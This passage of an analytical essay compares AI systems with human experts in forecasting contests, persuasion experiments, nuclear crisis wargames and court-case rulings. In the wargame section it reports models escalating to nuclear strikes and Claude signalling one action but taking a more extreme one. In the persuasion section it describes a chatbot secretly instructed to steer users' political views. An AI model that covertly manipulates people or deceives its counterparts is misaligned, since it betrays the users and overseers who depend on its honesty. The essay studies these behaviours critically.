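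Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts and so has a stake in the answer, disputes the comparison, and some of its points are strong. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, mostly alone and with little updating, so the Forecasting Research Institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later questions. The institute agrees that this estimate grows less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. In a comment on the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, a reader makes the opposite complaint, that the benchmark is unfair to AI because it compares a single model with the median of a crowd of superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than the crowd's typical member.

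A more serious problem is that AI systems can see the current market price on market questions and copy it. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) examined all 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August 2026. Of those with enough resolved market questions, 442 did worse than the price, and none beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi and the superforecaster median came closest. A high rank on these questions may therefore show only that a system copied the market price without making it much worse.

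According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times ran a small test comparing an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest rate decisions from November 2024 onward. The AI matched the market but relied heavily on market-based trackers. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters were at 100%, the market was in the low 90s and the AI fell below 90% before catching up. The superforecasters were right to be more confident, but the advantage on a single decision is tiny, because a 92% forecast scores only 0.0064 Brier points worse than a 100% forecast when the event happens.

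### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus, a forecasting website, pits AI systems, or bots, against ten professional forecasters on the same questions in each season of its FutureEval contest. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter, according to *FutureEval Spring Results*. The professionals answered 99 of them, and Metaculus compared their team's forecasts with those of a team made from the ten best bots.

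Metaculus uses a different score here. For a yes-or-no question, it takes the natural logarithm of the probability each team gave to the actual outcome, subtracts the professionals' logarithm from the bots', and multiplies by 100. The score is zero if both teams gave the same probability. If the professionals gave the actual outcome 61% and the bots gave it 50%, the bots score 100 × (ln 0.50 − ln 0.61), or about −20.

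*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for each season. The table's third column converts them into the extra probability that the professionals gave, on average, to the right answer, as if all the questions were yes-or-no.

| Season | Bot team's score | Professionals' extra probability | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | 12% | yes |
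| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | 9% | no |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | 19% | yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | 22% | yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.3% | no |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% | no |

The 22% is relative, so it turns a forecast of 50% into 61%. The latest lead of 0.26 points would turn 50% into about 50.1%, and two equally good teams would differ by at least that much about 94% of the time. The professionals' lead shrank 77-fold between mid-2025 and summer 2026. This does not mean the bots became 77 times as good, because the ratio would be infinite if the teams tied exactly.

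Individual results favour the humans more. Four of the ten professionals ranked above every bot in summer 2026, and six were in the top ten, down from nine in spring. If the best bots were as skilled as the professionals, a few of the 274 should have ranked above them by luck. Adding weak forecasters to a team can lower its accuracy, and a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, much worse than a team of the ten best.

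AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, an open contest for people and bots, taking the top two places in September 2026. No AI had won the seasonal Cup before, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people had taken the top two places in spring. It also warns that the Cup has only about fifty questions and involves a lot of luck.

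A high place in the Cup can also be misleading because many entrants hardly take part. Metaculus's own simple bot came 37th of 551 in summer 2025, but *AI forecasting in 2026* also ranks it against only the entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and among those it came 37th of 51. The September winners beat those committed forecasters too, so their result is much stronger. Still, the ten professionals are harder opponents than a field of people who chose to enter.

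The blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology* counts Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those already falsified or soon to be. For forecasting, this is premature. AI has caught up far faster than many people expected, but Narayanan and Kapoor predicted only that it would not pull ahead by a meaningful amount, and their theory implies a tie. The real test is whether AI pulls ahead in the seasons after a tie, and there has been only one such season so far.

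That test is also becoming harder to interpret. De Neufville (2026) says in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their analysis. A contest between professionals and bots may therefore partly compare AI with people who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than such people.

### How far a forecast can improve

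Suppose that every question in a tournament has a true chance of either 90% or 10%, given all that anyone can know when forecasts are due. A perfect forecaster gives exactly those probabilities. Nine times in ten the likelier outcome happens and the penalty is 0.1² = 0.01. One time in ten it does not, and the penalty is 0.9² = 0.81. The average is

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09

A human team that averages 0.12 is therefore already close to the lowest achievable average. A perfect AI would average 0.09, a quarter lower, so a tenfold improvement to 0.012 is impossible.

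More generally, if the true chance is p and the forecast is f, the expected Brier score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Only the second part depends on skill. For the human team it averages 0.03, which means missing the true chance by about 17 percentage points on a typical question. An AI could reduce this part tenfold, to 0.003, and miss by only about 5 points. Its published overall score would then be 0.093, less than a quarter better than the team's 0.12. Over thousands of decisions, even that improvement could be worth a great deal, as with the trader who wins 51% of bets.

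The best reply to this argument is that the floor depends on what a forecaster knows. Much of what once seemed to be chance in the weather was missing information. Rain on Saturday may look random to someone with only a barometer, but a service with satellites and a computer model can often predict it. Five-day weather forecasts are now about as accurate as one-day forecasts were around 1980.

AI may improve political forecasting by reading more. De Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, says its system interpreted Ethiopian election results in Amharic and monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. He estimates that a language model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. He used to believe AI lacked the judgement to compete, but now thinks human forecasters often use judgement in place of analysis that would take them too long.

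Lowering the score from 0.12 to 0.012 would require information good enough to justify almost 99% confidence on questions where the best answer is now 90%. That seems possible for an election after most of the votes are in, but much harder a year before a coup, when the officers involved may not have made up their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor do not measure the lowest achievable score for geopolitical questions. On ForecastBench, superforecasters scored 0.081, which showed that GPT-4.5's 0.101 was not the limit, and a later system could score lower than the superforecasters.

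AI has more room to improve on human forecasters in cost and speed than in accuracy. Alexander (2026) estimates in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. An AI system with the same Brier score might answer in half an hour for a few dollars.

Officials also need answers to conditional questions, which these contests rarely include. A foreign minister considering sanctions wants to know how they would change the chance of a ceasefire, and the overall chance is of limited use. Alexander lists such questions among the remaining challenges for AI forecasters. Human forecasters' answers are also hard to score, because nobody sees what would have happened if the minister had decided differently.

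### Debaters, canvassers and donations

In June 2026 researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, released the most thorough comparison of AI and human persuaders so far. The November version of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

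In the studies of political opinion, participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a person or an AI that tried to raise that rating, and rated the statement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The best persuaders in most groups could win up to £1,000.

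| Persuaders | Points gained over the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for the coaching and spent about eight hours with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they used about 50% more facts, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers calculated 318 individual scores across these debaters and the online workers, and none exceeded the AI's average.

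The AI's advantage came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it was only as persuasive as the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how much people changed their views than the number of accurate claims. Participants mostly could not tell which persuaders were giving them false information.

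The AI wrote more than 500 times as fast as the elite debaters but shifted opinions only about one and a half times as much. Readers still had to read at their usual pace, and many held views that no message would change.

The largest ratio came from a test with real money. People talked with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for Save the Children, then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

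Most of the effects faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the charity study, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision four and a half months later.

The results of Hackenburg and colleagues contradict the idea that trained people are already close to the limit of persuasion, at least in text. Face-to-face canvassing could turn out differently. The results also show that speed matters in persuasion, where Narayanan and Kapoor had expected it to matter little, and a campaign that uses an AI has no reason to slow it down. A defender of their essay could still reply that the AI only tied with people when slowed to human speed, which shows no superior skill in argument, and that the essay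 had allowed for limited human patience.

The literal prediction has not been refuted, because it concerns acts against a person's own interests, and changing a survey answer is not such an act. Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test in which people donated a £20 bonus to charity, since people often donate willingly, and the same objection applies more strongly to £1. Researchers cannot ethically talk people into ruinous choices, so the evidence may have to come from fraud cases.

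### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

A persuasive AI has little influence if the subject never comes up. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group used a version secretly instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the topic fitted naturally. The others used a normal version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

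The researchers then counted support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in favour. The single open conversation moved votes by 21 percentage points, and eight weeks of covert persuasion moved them by 1 point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7). On a finer scale based on three questions, covert persuasion had a small effect, about a tenth as large as that of the open conversation.

The chatbot rarely had occasion to follow its secret instructions. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to encourage it. This only partly explains the weak effect. People whose earlier chats gave the chatbot more chances to raise the topic heard more of the arguments, but their views shifted no more than other people's, possibly because a passing remark is much less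 persuasive than a sustained discussion. The group also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

This experiment had no human persuaders, so it cannot show whether AI is better than a professional. Its results do show that paid, head-on debates exaggerate how persuasive a chatbot is in everyday use. Velez and colleagues add that a company willing to train a model specifically for persuasion might produce larger effects than their restrained instructions did, and that even a small effect could matter in a close election.

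Rarity offers less protection inside an institution. An official who asks an AI adviser whether to support a policy has already raised the subject and wants a detailed answer, much like the participants in the open conversation. If the adviser's case depends on many claims, the official's staff have to check them at human speed.

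## Nuclear and geopolitical crises: models and security experts in simulations

No two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war, so researchers cannot score an AI adviser against past cases, as they can for elections or share prices. Instead they use simulations called wargames, which armed forces have long run to train officers and to study how people decide under pressure. In recent years several research teams have used language models as the players.

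### How a crisis simulation works

Each player or team takes a role, such as a president or the president's advisory council. A briefing describes the dispute, the forces on each side and the leader's aims. The players then choose from a list of actions that might range from a phone call to an invasion. The organisers decide what happens as a result, tell the players and start the next round.

To compare players, researchers rank the actions on a scale of escalation. The idea goes back to Herman Kahn, an American strategist who in 1965 described a ladder of 44 rungs leading up to all-out nuclear war.

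A wargame's design can determine its result. If eight of the ten actions on a list are military, even a player who picks at random will look warlike. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point out that much of a wargame's value lies in how and why people decide, not just what they choose, so organisers question the players afterwards.

### Payne's nuclear crisis games

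Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the best-known recent simulation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns.

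In each turn, a model assessed the crisis, its rival and its own abilities, then forecast the rival's move. It then signaled what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides moved at the same time. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew about it.

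The list had 30 actions. Each had a value on an escalation ladder, but the models saw only the descriptions.

| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Surrender completely |
| −15 | Cease military activities and propose a ceasefire |
| 0 | Return to pre-crisis positions |
| 60 | Exchange artillery fire, launch limited air strikes |
| 100 | Wage all-out conventional war |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" |
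| 450 | Hit a military target with a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon |
| 850 | Threaten major cities with nuclear attack |
| 1000 | Attack the capital and population centres with nuclear weapons |

In 95% of the games at least one side reached 450 or higher, and in 76% at least one side reached 850. Payne describes the first figure as tactical nuclear use. But the actions at 850 and 950 are threats against cities, which this ladder ranks above a battlefield nuclear strike. Three times, a state made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon, so the share of games with a real strike may be somewhat lower than 95%. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for nuclear signalling, a milder act. The study supports both descriptions, because both sides also reached at least 125 in 95% of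 the games.

All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of a game whose briefing warned of an imminent enemy strike. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose actions at 725 and 950, and simulated accidents then raised them to 1000, the level of all-out nuclear war.

No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list. The mildest action any model took, a return to pre-crisis positions, made up 6.9% of all choices. After a nuclear move, the rival took a less extreme action on the next turn in only 25% of cases, and less often after moves at 450 or above.

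Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. Against the other two models, it lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of its eight deadline games. It reached 450 in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. A ministry that tested this model only without deadlines would have thought it very cautious.

### The reasoning Payne calls sophisticated

Payne bases this judgement on about 780,000 words of the models' explanations, which include inferences about rivals' beliefs and comments on the models' own reputations and weaknesses. Claude's forecasts came within 50 points of the rival's actual move 66% of the time, compared with 59% for GPT-5.2 and 51% for Gemini.

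In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) was especially struck by what looked like deliberate deception by Claude. When Claude took actions below 200 on the ladder, they matched its signals 84% of the time. Between 200 and 500, its actions were more extreme than its signals 70% of the time. Payne quotes Claude's explanation that a dramatic escalation would exploit the rival's expectation of restraint.

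That explanation is better evidence of deception than the percentages are. Payne counts a signal as honest if the action falls within 50 points of it, so a model that signals artillery fire (60) and then starts an all-out conventional war (100) counts as honest. Most neighbouring nuclear options are more than 50 points apart, so going even one step above the signal usually counts as dishonest. This scale may explain part of the difference between Claude's honesty at low levels and its deception at high levels. According to one of the study's appendices, a rival saw each signal only after the turn ended. If so, a false signal could affect later trust but could not mislead the rival about the move it described.

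Good analysis did not always produce a good forecast. In one game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's habit of "crying wolf" might hide preparations for a strategic strike. It still predicted another threat, and GPT-5.2's next move ended in all-out nuclear war.

The format also required much of this reasoning. Every turn, the models had to rate their rival's honesty and their own forecasting skill, and give a signal separately from an action. The study shows that they could reason about strategy at length when prompted, which is still impressive for general-purpose chatbots.

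### What the game rewarded

Payne's scoring gave territory to whichever side took the more extreme action, and more of it when the gap between the two sides' actions was larger. A side that gained enough territory won outright. The briefings also favored escalation. One stated that backing down would make allies defect, and another that success "requires decisive nuclear action". Conceding was usually a losing move under these rules, which makes it less surprising that nobody did it.

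The rules also affect which behaviour looks skilful. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns, neither side went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons, and little territory changed hands. Payne calls GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games "pathologically passive", but two real governments would have good reason to be pleased if they got through a crisis this way.

A small experiment supports the idea that the goal matters. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, had AI players act for two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, in a border dispute. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely. They avoided war, and did so again after Red received new tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear strikes began only when the researchers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. The researchers ran each version just a few times, and their game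 differed from Payne's in at least two ways, so they do not claim to know which difference mattered.

Another explanation is the text that models learn from. Panda and Reddie observe that the classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that much less has been published on how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, while their private doubts rarely reach the training data. Earlier experiments are consistent with this explanation. *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) found some form of escalation in all five models tested. Jacquelyn Schneider, a member of that team, compared the AI players to Curtis LeMay, an American general famous for his aggressive views on nuclear weapons.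 But she added, in remarks quoted by The Decoder, that "we don't really know why" they behave this way.

Both explanations could be partly right. A model may have learned mostly aggressive strategies but use them only in games where it has something to win.

Payne's study cannot separate the effect of the game from the effect of the models, because no people played it. If security experts played the same 21 games and reached 450 in 20 of them, Payne's result would mainly reflect the game. We would learn a good deal about the models if the experts reached it in only two. Payne instead compares the models with history, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That comparison is weak, because real leaders do not play for points and their cities can be destroyed. League and Dawson add that wargames push human players towards action in a way that real crises do not. Payne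 himself suggests that the historical taboo on nuclear use might break under enough pressure, since the only nuclear crises we can study ended without a strike.

### Security experts and language models in 2024

In an older study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 people with backgrounds in the military, intelligence, government or academic research and put them in 48 teams. The teams advised an American president in a fictional crisis near Taiwan. Their orders, from highest to lowest priority, were to protect American lives, protect the fleet and avoid escalation.

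The game had two rounds and 21 possible actions. In the first round, the teams set rules for when the fleet could open fire and how it could use a new AI-controlled weapon. In the second, the weapon had misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia, and the teams planned a response. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played separately from the experts with the same material, and each model wrote out a whole team's discussion before choosing its actions.

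The researchers compared how often the experts and each model chose each action. They found no statistically significant difference on 16 of the 21 actions for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. These counts compare groups of games, so they don't measure how often a model would give the same advice as a particular team. With only 48 human teams, some real differences may also have been too small to detect.

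The count gives every action equal weight, which can be badly misleading. An adviser who agrees with colleagues about sanctions, intelligence and diplomacy can still start a war by differing on one other decision. GPT-3.5 matched the experts on the most actions, but it was also more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese ships.

The models were more aggressive than the experts in some respects and less in others. All three were more inclined to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o used the AI weapon more for automated targeting. After a cautious first round, 65% of the human teams became aggressive in the second, compared with 73% for GPT-4, a difference within the margin of error, and about 85% for the other two models.

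The discussions were much less realistic than the choices. The simulated advisers made short statements and hardly ever disagreed, even when the researchers told them to debate. Describing every adviser as a "strict pacifist" or every adviser as an "aggressive sociopath" made no significant difference to the team's choices. All three models are now far out of date, and the researchers expected better models to write better discussions. The study is useful today mainly for its method of giving security experts and models the same scenario.

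### Students and language models in 2026

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent study with more scenarios but less experienced players. It used four classroom simulations about the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. The human players were groups of MBA students, each acting for one country or organisation. In each round, every group made one economic, one security and one political choice. Six models received the same briefings and the same lists of three to six options.

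| Model | Same choice as students, round 1 | Same choice as students, round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 54% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 26% |
| Mistral 3 | 48% | 16% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 46% | 33% |
| Qwen 3.5-Plus | 32% | 27% |
| Grok 4.1 | 25% | 23% |

A model choosing at random among three to six options would match the students 17% to 33% of the time. Four of the models did clearly better than that in the first round, but none did in the second.

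Solopova and colleagues suggest that models and people diverge as a crisis grows more complex. A simpler possible reason is that the students learned and discussed the results of the first round before making their second set of choices. Under the published prompt, a model decides both rounds for every country in a single answer, so the models apparently had to plan the second round without knowing those results. The students also faced rival groups, while each model controlled all sides.

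The study also does not show how often two human groups with the same role would have agreed, because each group of students had a different role. If that figure were 55%, Gemini's 54% agreement in the first round would be about as high as another human group's.

An agreement rate doesn't measure how far apart two choices are, so the researchers also compared severity, which the instructors had rated on a six-level scale from low to extreme. As the United States in the Taiwan scenario, the students and ChatGPT both imposed sanctions on members of the Chinese Communist Party, the mildest of five economic options. Gemini cut exports of semiconductor technology to China by 10%, and Grok cut them by 50%. Both cuts count as mismatches, though Grok's was much harsher. Across all the scenarios, every model chose more severe actions in the second round than in the first. Severity rose most for Mistral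 and least for Qwen. The students also became harsher, but their choices were moderate compared with the models'.

Strategic stability and de-escalation was the main theme in 34% to 38% of the models' explanations, followed by economic interests and then cooperation with allies. Claude wrote more about alliances and institutions, and Grok more about economics. GPT-4o labelled the themes, and people checked some of its labels. The most common label covers both avoiding escalation and deterring an enemy, which can require opposite policies. The researchers did not analyse the students' explanations, so they could compare the models' arguments only with one another.

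GPT-5.2 mostly wrote about stability in this study, which gave it a classroom briefing and a list of options from phone calls to military operations. In Payne's study, it reached 450 on the nuclear ladder every time it had a deadline. A single simulation is therefore a poor guide to how a model would advise a government.

### Fluency, agreement and better outcomes

A model may write fluently about strategy, make the same choices as experts, or make choices that lead to better outcomes than theirs. These possible findings are easy to confuse, and the studies measured different things.

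| Study | Reasoning about strategy | Agreement with people | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Yes, from written analysis and forecasts | No human players | Only wins under the game's own rules |
| Lamparth and colleagues | Partly, by reading simulated discussions | Yes, with security experts | No, because the game has no best action |
| Solopova and colleagues | Only the type of argument | Yes, with students | No |

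None of these studies tested whether a government would be better off with a model's advice, which the claim about AI's superior judgement requires. Solopova and colleagues state that similarity between choices is not evidence that the choices are good.

Even a precise measure of how often a model agrees with experts would not show how good its advice is. Suppose every decision has two options, and experts pick the better one 70% of the time. A model that always agrees with them is also right 70% of the time, so it cannot outperform them. A model that agrees with them on 80% of decisions could be right 90% of the time if every disagreement corrects an expert's mistake. If every disagreement instead replaces a good choice with a bad one, the model is right only 50% of the time, which is no better than chance.

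### When a model and the experts disagree

Many researchers treat such disagreement as a warning about the model. *Why the Military Can't Trust AI*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, warns in its subtitle that language models "can make bad decisions" and could trigger nuclear war. There are good reasons to trust the experts more than the models. Experts have professional knowledge that nobody has written down, and some have seen how officials weigh such decisions in private. Some of the models' failures are also errors whichever policy is right. For example, a model should not make the same choices when simulating a team of pacifists as when simulating a team of sociopaths.

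The opposite reading is that the experts are wrong. Tetlock's research on political forecasts showed how poor expert judgement can be, and crises add fear and fatigue. Rautenbach's *Play to prevent* notes that decision-support tools could in theory reduce human biases, but that models have also shown escalatory tendencies. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, fear that AI will amplify human blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm leaders with information. If they are right, a biased expert and a model trained on such experts' writing could agree and both be wrong.

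The Cuban missile crisis shows how hard it is to choose between these readings. America's top military commanders urged Kennedy to bomb the Soviet missile sites, but he chose a naval blockade. An AI that recommended the blockade would have contradicted some of the country's most experienced experts. Historians later learned that Soviet forces in Cuba already had tactical nuclear weapons, which makes the commanders' advice look far more dangerous, though nobody knows what would have happened after an air strike.

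Simulations let researchers play both choices to the end, but they do not solve this problem because the designers determine the ending. If Payne had deducted points for every nuclear explosion, GPT-5.2 might have won the open-ended games with the same restrained behaviour. Asking a model to decide the consequences makes the problem worse. Matlin (2026) warns in *Position* that the model's language then determines both what a player attempts and what counts as having happened.

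Simulations are better at exposing failures than at proving good judgement. Matlin recommends using them to stress-test AI systems that influence decisions, and argues that no government should rely on an AI-run wargame for policy without separate evidence that this is safe. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, presents AI as more promising for exploring how crises might unfold than for making decisions. League and Dawson want controlled experiments that change one feature of a game at a time and repeat the game often enough for reliable statistics. If human teams played the same games, such experiments could show whether models escalate more than people do, and under which conditions. They could not show whether the models or the people had chosen better unless everyone first agreed that the game's consequences were realistic.

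## Court decisions: AI given the same cases as judges

A court case comes with a written record and written law, so researchers can give a judge and a model the same file and compare their rulings. The designers of a crisis simulation, by contrast, have to invent the consequences of each move. Court cases therefore allow the closest comparison so far between AI and actual officials.

### A war crimes appeal

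The best-known comparison repeats with AI an older experiment on 31 American federal judges. *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016) adapted a real case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior officer had supplied an army that committed atrocities against civilians, and a trial court had convicted him of aiding and abetting war crimes. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes. The judges had an hour to uphold or reverse the conviction.

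Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant's character. Some judges received an earlier ruling that such proof was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction, and others received one that required it. The defendant was either a remorseful man who had joined a reconciliation commission after the war or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal. His later conduct had little or no bearing on the legal question. His character had a large effect on the judges' decisions, and the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more.

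In *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, Spamann and Klöhn (2024) gave the same case to 91 students from elite American law schools. Unlike the judges, the students followed the precedent and ignored the defendant's character.

Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and Shivam Saran then put an AI model in the judge's seat. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, which first circulated in January 2025, ran OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions, for a total of 100 decisions. These are the shares that upheld the conviction, worked out from the differences they report:

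| Precedent favours | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Remorseful | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Upholding | Unrepentant | 100% | 92% | 96% |
| Reversing | Remorseful | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversing | Unrepentant | 88% | 61% | 72% |

Most of the difference between the model and the judges is in the first row, where precedent favoured conviction but the defendant was remorseful. There, GPT-4o always upheld the conviction, while most judges reversed it.

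Posner and Saran conclude that the model was a "formalist", meaning that it applied legal rules and disregarded everything else. But the lower rows show that when the precedent favoured reversal, GPT-4o still upheld the conviction about three times in four, and the students came closer to following the law. Across all four versions, the model's decision matched the precedent 61% of the time, compared with about 42% for the judges. The precedent was persuasive, not binding, so judges could depart from it without breaking a rule.

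The judges had the full trial judgment of about 164,000 words, but could hardly have read it in an hour. It was too long for GPT-4o, which worked from summaries it had written itself. Three of the judges wrote reasons that contradicted their own decisions, which GPT-4o never did.

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges by telling it that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. GPT-4o often mentioned the defendant's reconciliation work but dismissed it as irrelevant. When asked how 25 federal judges would vote, it predicted in every version of the case that 17 or 18 would uphold the conviction.

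### A car accident and GPT-5

After testing GPT-5 on a war crimes appeal, which few judges ever hear, Posner and Saran (2026) gave it a more ordinary case in *Silicon Formalism*. Klerman and Spamann (2022) had put the same case to 61 federal judges in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*. In the case, a woman suffers terrible injuries while a friend is driving, and a court values her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. The judge must decide whether to apply Kansas law, which limits such damages to $250,000, or Nebraska law, which has no limit.

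In half of the versions, the court is in Wyoming, where a fixed rule applies the law of the state where the accident happened. In the other half, it is in South Dakota, which uses a looser standard and applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took that to be the state where both people lived. In every version, the accident happened in a different state from the one where they lived. The researchers also varied whether the injured woman or the driver was more sympathetic, which made eight versions.

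GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer in all 200 runs. The judges, who had 50 minutes each, gave it 52% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. More judges happened to receive the harder versions, and weighting all eight versions equally raises their score to about 61%. Sympathy had no significant effect on the judges or the model.

| Decision-maker | Followed the law |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% |
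| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 90% |
| o4-mini | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75% |
| Federal judges | 52% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% |

GPT-4.1 scored 50% because it always chose the law of the state where both people lived, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. Copies of one model make the same errors, so if all Wyoming courts had relied on GPT-4.1, they would have decided every case of this kind wrongly.

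GPT-5 made no errors in the experiment's 200 runs, but these were repeated attempts at eight versions of one dispute, so they provide little evidence of how often it would err in other disputes. If they had been 200 independent cases, its true error rate would probably be below 1.5%. The judges' rate of 48% would then be at least 32 times as high, which would support a claim of a tenfold advantage in error rates.

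The ratio also depends on what counts as an error. Posner and Saran doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one correct answer, since judges applying it must weigh several connections, including the place of injury. In the Wyoming versions, where the rule is clear, the judges were right about 77% of the time on average, and GPT-5 made no errors in 100 runs. By the same calculation, the judges' error rate would be at least about eight times GPT-5's, though the question required little more than finding and applying the right rule.

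### Whether strict rule-following is better judgement

If judging means applying rules to facts, GPT-5 was clearly the better judge. When a judge works this way, people in similar situations get the same result and can predict it. *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism* (Kieffaber, 2026) argues that textualists, who want judges to apply the words of a law as written, have to welcome AI judges if they sincerely hold that view.

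Legal realists, whose school dates from the early twentieth century, think that judges also consider fairness and consequences, and many of them think judges should. A legislature can't foresee every case, and a rule that works well in general can produce a cruel result. On this view, a model that never bends a rule lacks part of a judge's skill. In an April 2026 lecture, Posner pointed out that law students apply the law as rigidly as the AI did, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" According to University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, he added that AI learns the "official story" of law from published opinions, which leave out much of what influences judges' decisions.

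The car accident case offers some evidence for the realists. Judges applied the Kansas limit in 31% of cases, although the law required it in 46%. They seem to have avoided it more often under South Dakota's looser standard than under Wyoming's rule. Many judges consider such limits unjust because they leave badly injured people without full compensation, and courts in 14 states have struck them down. Kansas's supreme court did so in 2019, a year or two after the experiment, so the judges who resisted the limit may have recognised early that the law was bad.

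But a wish for justice doesn't explain all of the judges' decisions. In one South Dakota version, the accident happened in Kansas, both people lived in Nebraska and the injured woman was the more sympathetic party. The expected legal answer and concern for the victim both favoured Nebraska, yet nearly half of the judges chose Kansas, so $500,000 depended on which judge heard the case. Some may have misread the facts, and others may have weighed the connections differently. In *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, a summary published by Lutzi (2023), Klerman and Spamann note that judges who were supposed to use the looser standard tended to apply the law of the accident's location instead.

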